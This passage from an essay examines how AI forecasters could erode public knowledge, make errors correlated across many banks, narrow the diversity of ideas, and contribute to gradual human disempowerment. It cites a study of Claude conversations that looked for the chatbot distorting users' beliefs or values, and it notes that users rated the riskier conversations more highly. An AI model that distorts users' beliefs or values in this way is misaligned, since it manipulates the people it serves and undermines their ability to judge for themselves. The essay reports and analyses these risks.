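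Whether general knowledge vanishes depends on how sharply people cut their effort when studying benefits them less. If a 1% fall in the benefit reduces effort by more than about 4%, a society that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it. Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens however much the society knew at first. If people respond less sharply, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. People can still end up worse off than with a less accurate AI, because the loss of general knowledge can outweigh the better advice.

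A response that strong seems unlikely for the people who produce most public knowledge. At the threshold, halving the reward for studying would cut effort by 94% (0.5⁴ is about 0.06). Scientists and reporters are also motivated by salaries, professional standards and curiosity, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that requirements such as years of medical training make effort less responsive. But the threshold depends on the model's other assumptions. If halving people's effort cut their contribution to public knowledge to a quarter instead of a half, the threshold would be 2%, and halving the reward would have to cut effort by only 75%. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has estimated the real figure. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and assumes that generations don't overlap. Some real people care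 about learning much more than others do, and older people can pass on what they know.

The model is also about personal advice, whereas a published forecast about colds is general knowledge. In the model, better sharing of general knowledge always makes people better off, and it encourages them to study. This suggests private forecasts are the bigger problem. The donor paid $8 for an analysis of 212 sources that nobody else will read unless she or FutureSearch publishes it. If forecasting companies published more of their research, with customers' permission, others could build on it or correct it.

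AI may also gather information itself. Acemoglu and colleagues add this possibility to their model and find that general knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. They think AI can produce new knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematical proofs. It is harder to see how AI could find out by itself whether a nasal spray works. It could design the trial and analyse the results, but somebody would have to give volunteers the spray and find out who caught a cold. A local official might also reveal a cover-up to a reporter he trusts but not to a chatbot.

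Forecasting companies have a reason to pay for facts, because a fact that rivals lack can improve a forecast. Mantic already gives its AI paywalled data. But companies will mostly pay for facts that bear on their clients' questions, and they may keep those facts secret. Few hedge funds will pay someone to sit through small-town council meetings, although reporters sometimes discover corruption that way.

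Acemoglu and colleagues discuss a stranger remedy, making AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would suppress the advice completely until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit how accurate the advice could be. The donor would not see the 7% at first, and would later get a vaguer answer. Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposal politically infeasible. Governments could more easily pay for statistics, research and local reporting, which would give people more of the facts without making the advice worse.

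### One mistake made everywhere

Suppose 100 banks each judge whether house prices will crash, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average, five are wrong. The chance that more than ten are wrong is about 1%, and the chance that all 100 are wrong is practically zero. If they all rely on the same AI forecaster instead, and it is wrong 3% of the time, the average number of mistaken banks falls to three, but the chance that all 100 are wrong at once rises to 3%.

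This is an improvement if a mistake does the same harm however many others make it. For example, a hundred people caught in the same unforecast shower are no worse off than if they had got wet on different days. But it makes things worse if failing together does much more harm than failing separately. The two arrangements do equal harm on average when 100 simultaneous failures are as bad as 167 separate ones, since 5 / 0.03 = 167. Bank failures could easily be worse than that. A healthy bank can buy one that fails alone, but if all banks fail together, no healthy bank is left to buy them, and people with no connection to banking lose their jobs.

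It also matters whether everyone is asking the same question. If a hundred charities used the same AI to assess a hundred unrelated projects, its errors would mostly affect different charities at different times. They would make the same mistake only if the AI had a general fault, such as excessive optimism about new medicines.

The assumption that the banks originally judged independently is unrealistic, because bankers read the same newspapers and copy one another. If they were independent, they could compare views before acting, and the majority would almost never be wrong, so they would not need the AI. How much protection they lose by adopting it depends on how varied their judgments were before. Using several AI suppliers would restore only some of this variety, because rival models tend to make similar errors.

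A better compromise might be for 80 banks to use the AI and 20 to keep their own methods. The average number of mistaken banks would rise from 3 to 3.4. But when the AI was wrong, an average of 19 of the other 20 would still be right and could keep lending. No bank would want to be one of the 20, since it would be wrong more often than its competitors. A regulator might therefore have to require some banks to keep their own methods, or pay them to, as governments pay for research that benefits everyone.

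Relying on a single system can also make people learn less. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In their model, replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. If the AI also updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations. The problem can build up if models learn from text that other models wrote. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that variety among models helps.

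People would also lose variety in their ideas. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a study in which ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. If the same happened with forecasting questions, thousands of analysts might each ask better questions but all overlook the same danger.

But agreement is sometimes valuable. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trustworthy AI advisers with shared methods could help humanity coordinate against common dangers, such as an uncontrolled race to build superhuman AI. If two governments get the same forecast of where an arms race will end, and each knows the other has seen it, they may find it easier to stop. Conflicting forecasts would make this harder. Goldhaber acknowledges that the advice may be too hard to check, and that relying on it could gradually disempower people.

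### Whether people can still object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human work, they need people less, and may gradually stop serving them. This can happen even if each step looks sensible to those who take it.

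AI forecasters could contribute to this. A minister who needs economists and local officials to tell him what his policy will do has to listen to them, and they can object when he does. If he can get a better forecast from an AI, he can ignore them. At least at first, this benefits both him and a public that wants the policy to work.

Most citizens already can't follow the reasons for many public decisions, such as why a central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point. They rely on economists, journalists and opposition parties to complain when the bank gets it wrong. They would lose this protection if those critics all consulted the same AI as the bank and had no other way to reach a view.

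Cheap forecasts could also make it easier to object to official decisions. Suppose a council plans to close a hospital because an AI gives a 90% chance that deaths won't rise. A resident who knows nothing about statistics can still point out that snow blocks the road to the next hospital every winter, and ask the council to run the forecast again. She can argue that short journeys matter to her even if longer ones cause no extra deaths. She can also buy a rival forecast for $8, though she could never have afforded an expert. But this works only if the council publishes its question and reasoning, and if somebody has a duty to answer her. If officials can just reply that the AI considered the snow, there is little more she can do.

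People may not want to object. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that relied on customer ratings could make the problem worse. These figures don't measure how many people adopt forecasts without thinking, and many who do so may be acting sensibly.

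Defenders of deference can point out that people have long relied on maps, doctors and weather forecasts without losing their freedom. But people can usually discover mistakes in these much sooner than in AI forecasts, and they have better alternatives.

| Source | When a user discovers a mistake | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Usually within minutes | Follow the road signs |
| Weather forecast | Usually within days | Try another weather service |
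| Doctor | Within days or years, or never | Get a second opinion, complain or sue |
| AI forecast for 2040 | In fourteen years, or never | Ask another AI, which may make the same mistake |

A government may gain a great deal from a forecast that makes its policies look good, whereas few people gain from a map that sends drivers the wrong way. A single chatbot could also supply both a person's forecasts and the news she needs to judge them, while maps and doctors influence only part of her life. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that when a few language models distribute most knowledge, power over what people learn shifts to the often private organisations that control those models.

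Withdrawing trust is also harder than it sounds. The donor can stop using an AI forecaster, but this won't stop her government from basing laws on its forecasts. The government may be unable to stop using the AI if it has dismissed its analysts and let its statistical office decline. It could test whether it still can by having some departments work without the AI for a month each year, on decisions where mistakes would do little harm. If their forecasts were much worse, the government would know that it couldn't yet do without the AI, and that threatening to replace it would not worry the company that supplies it.
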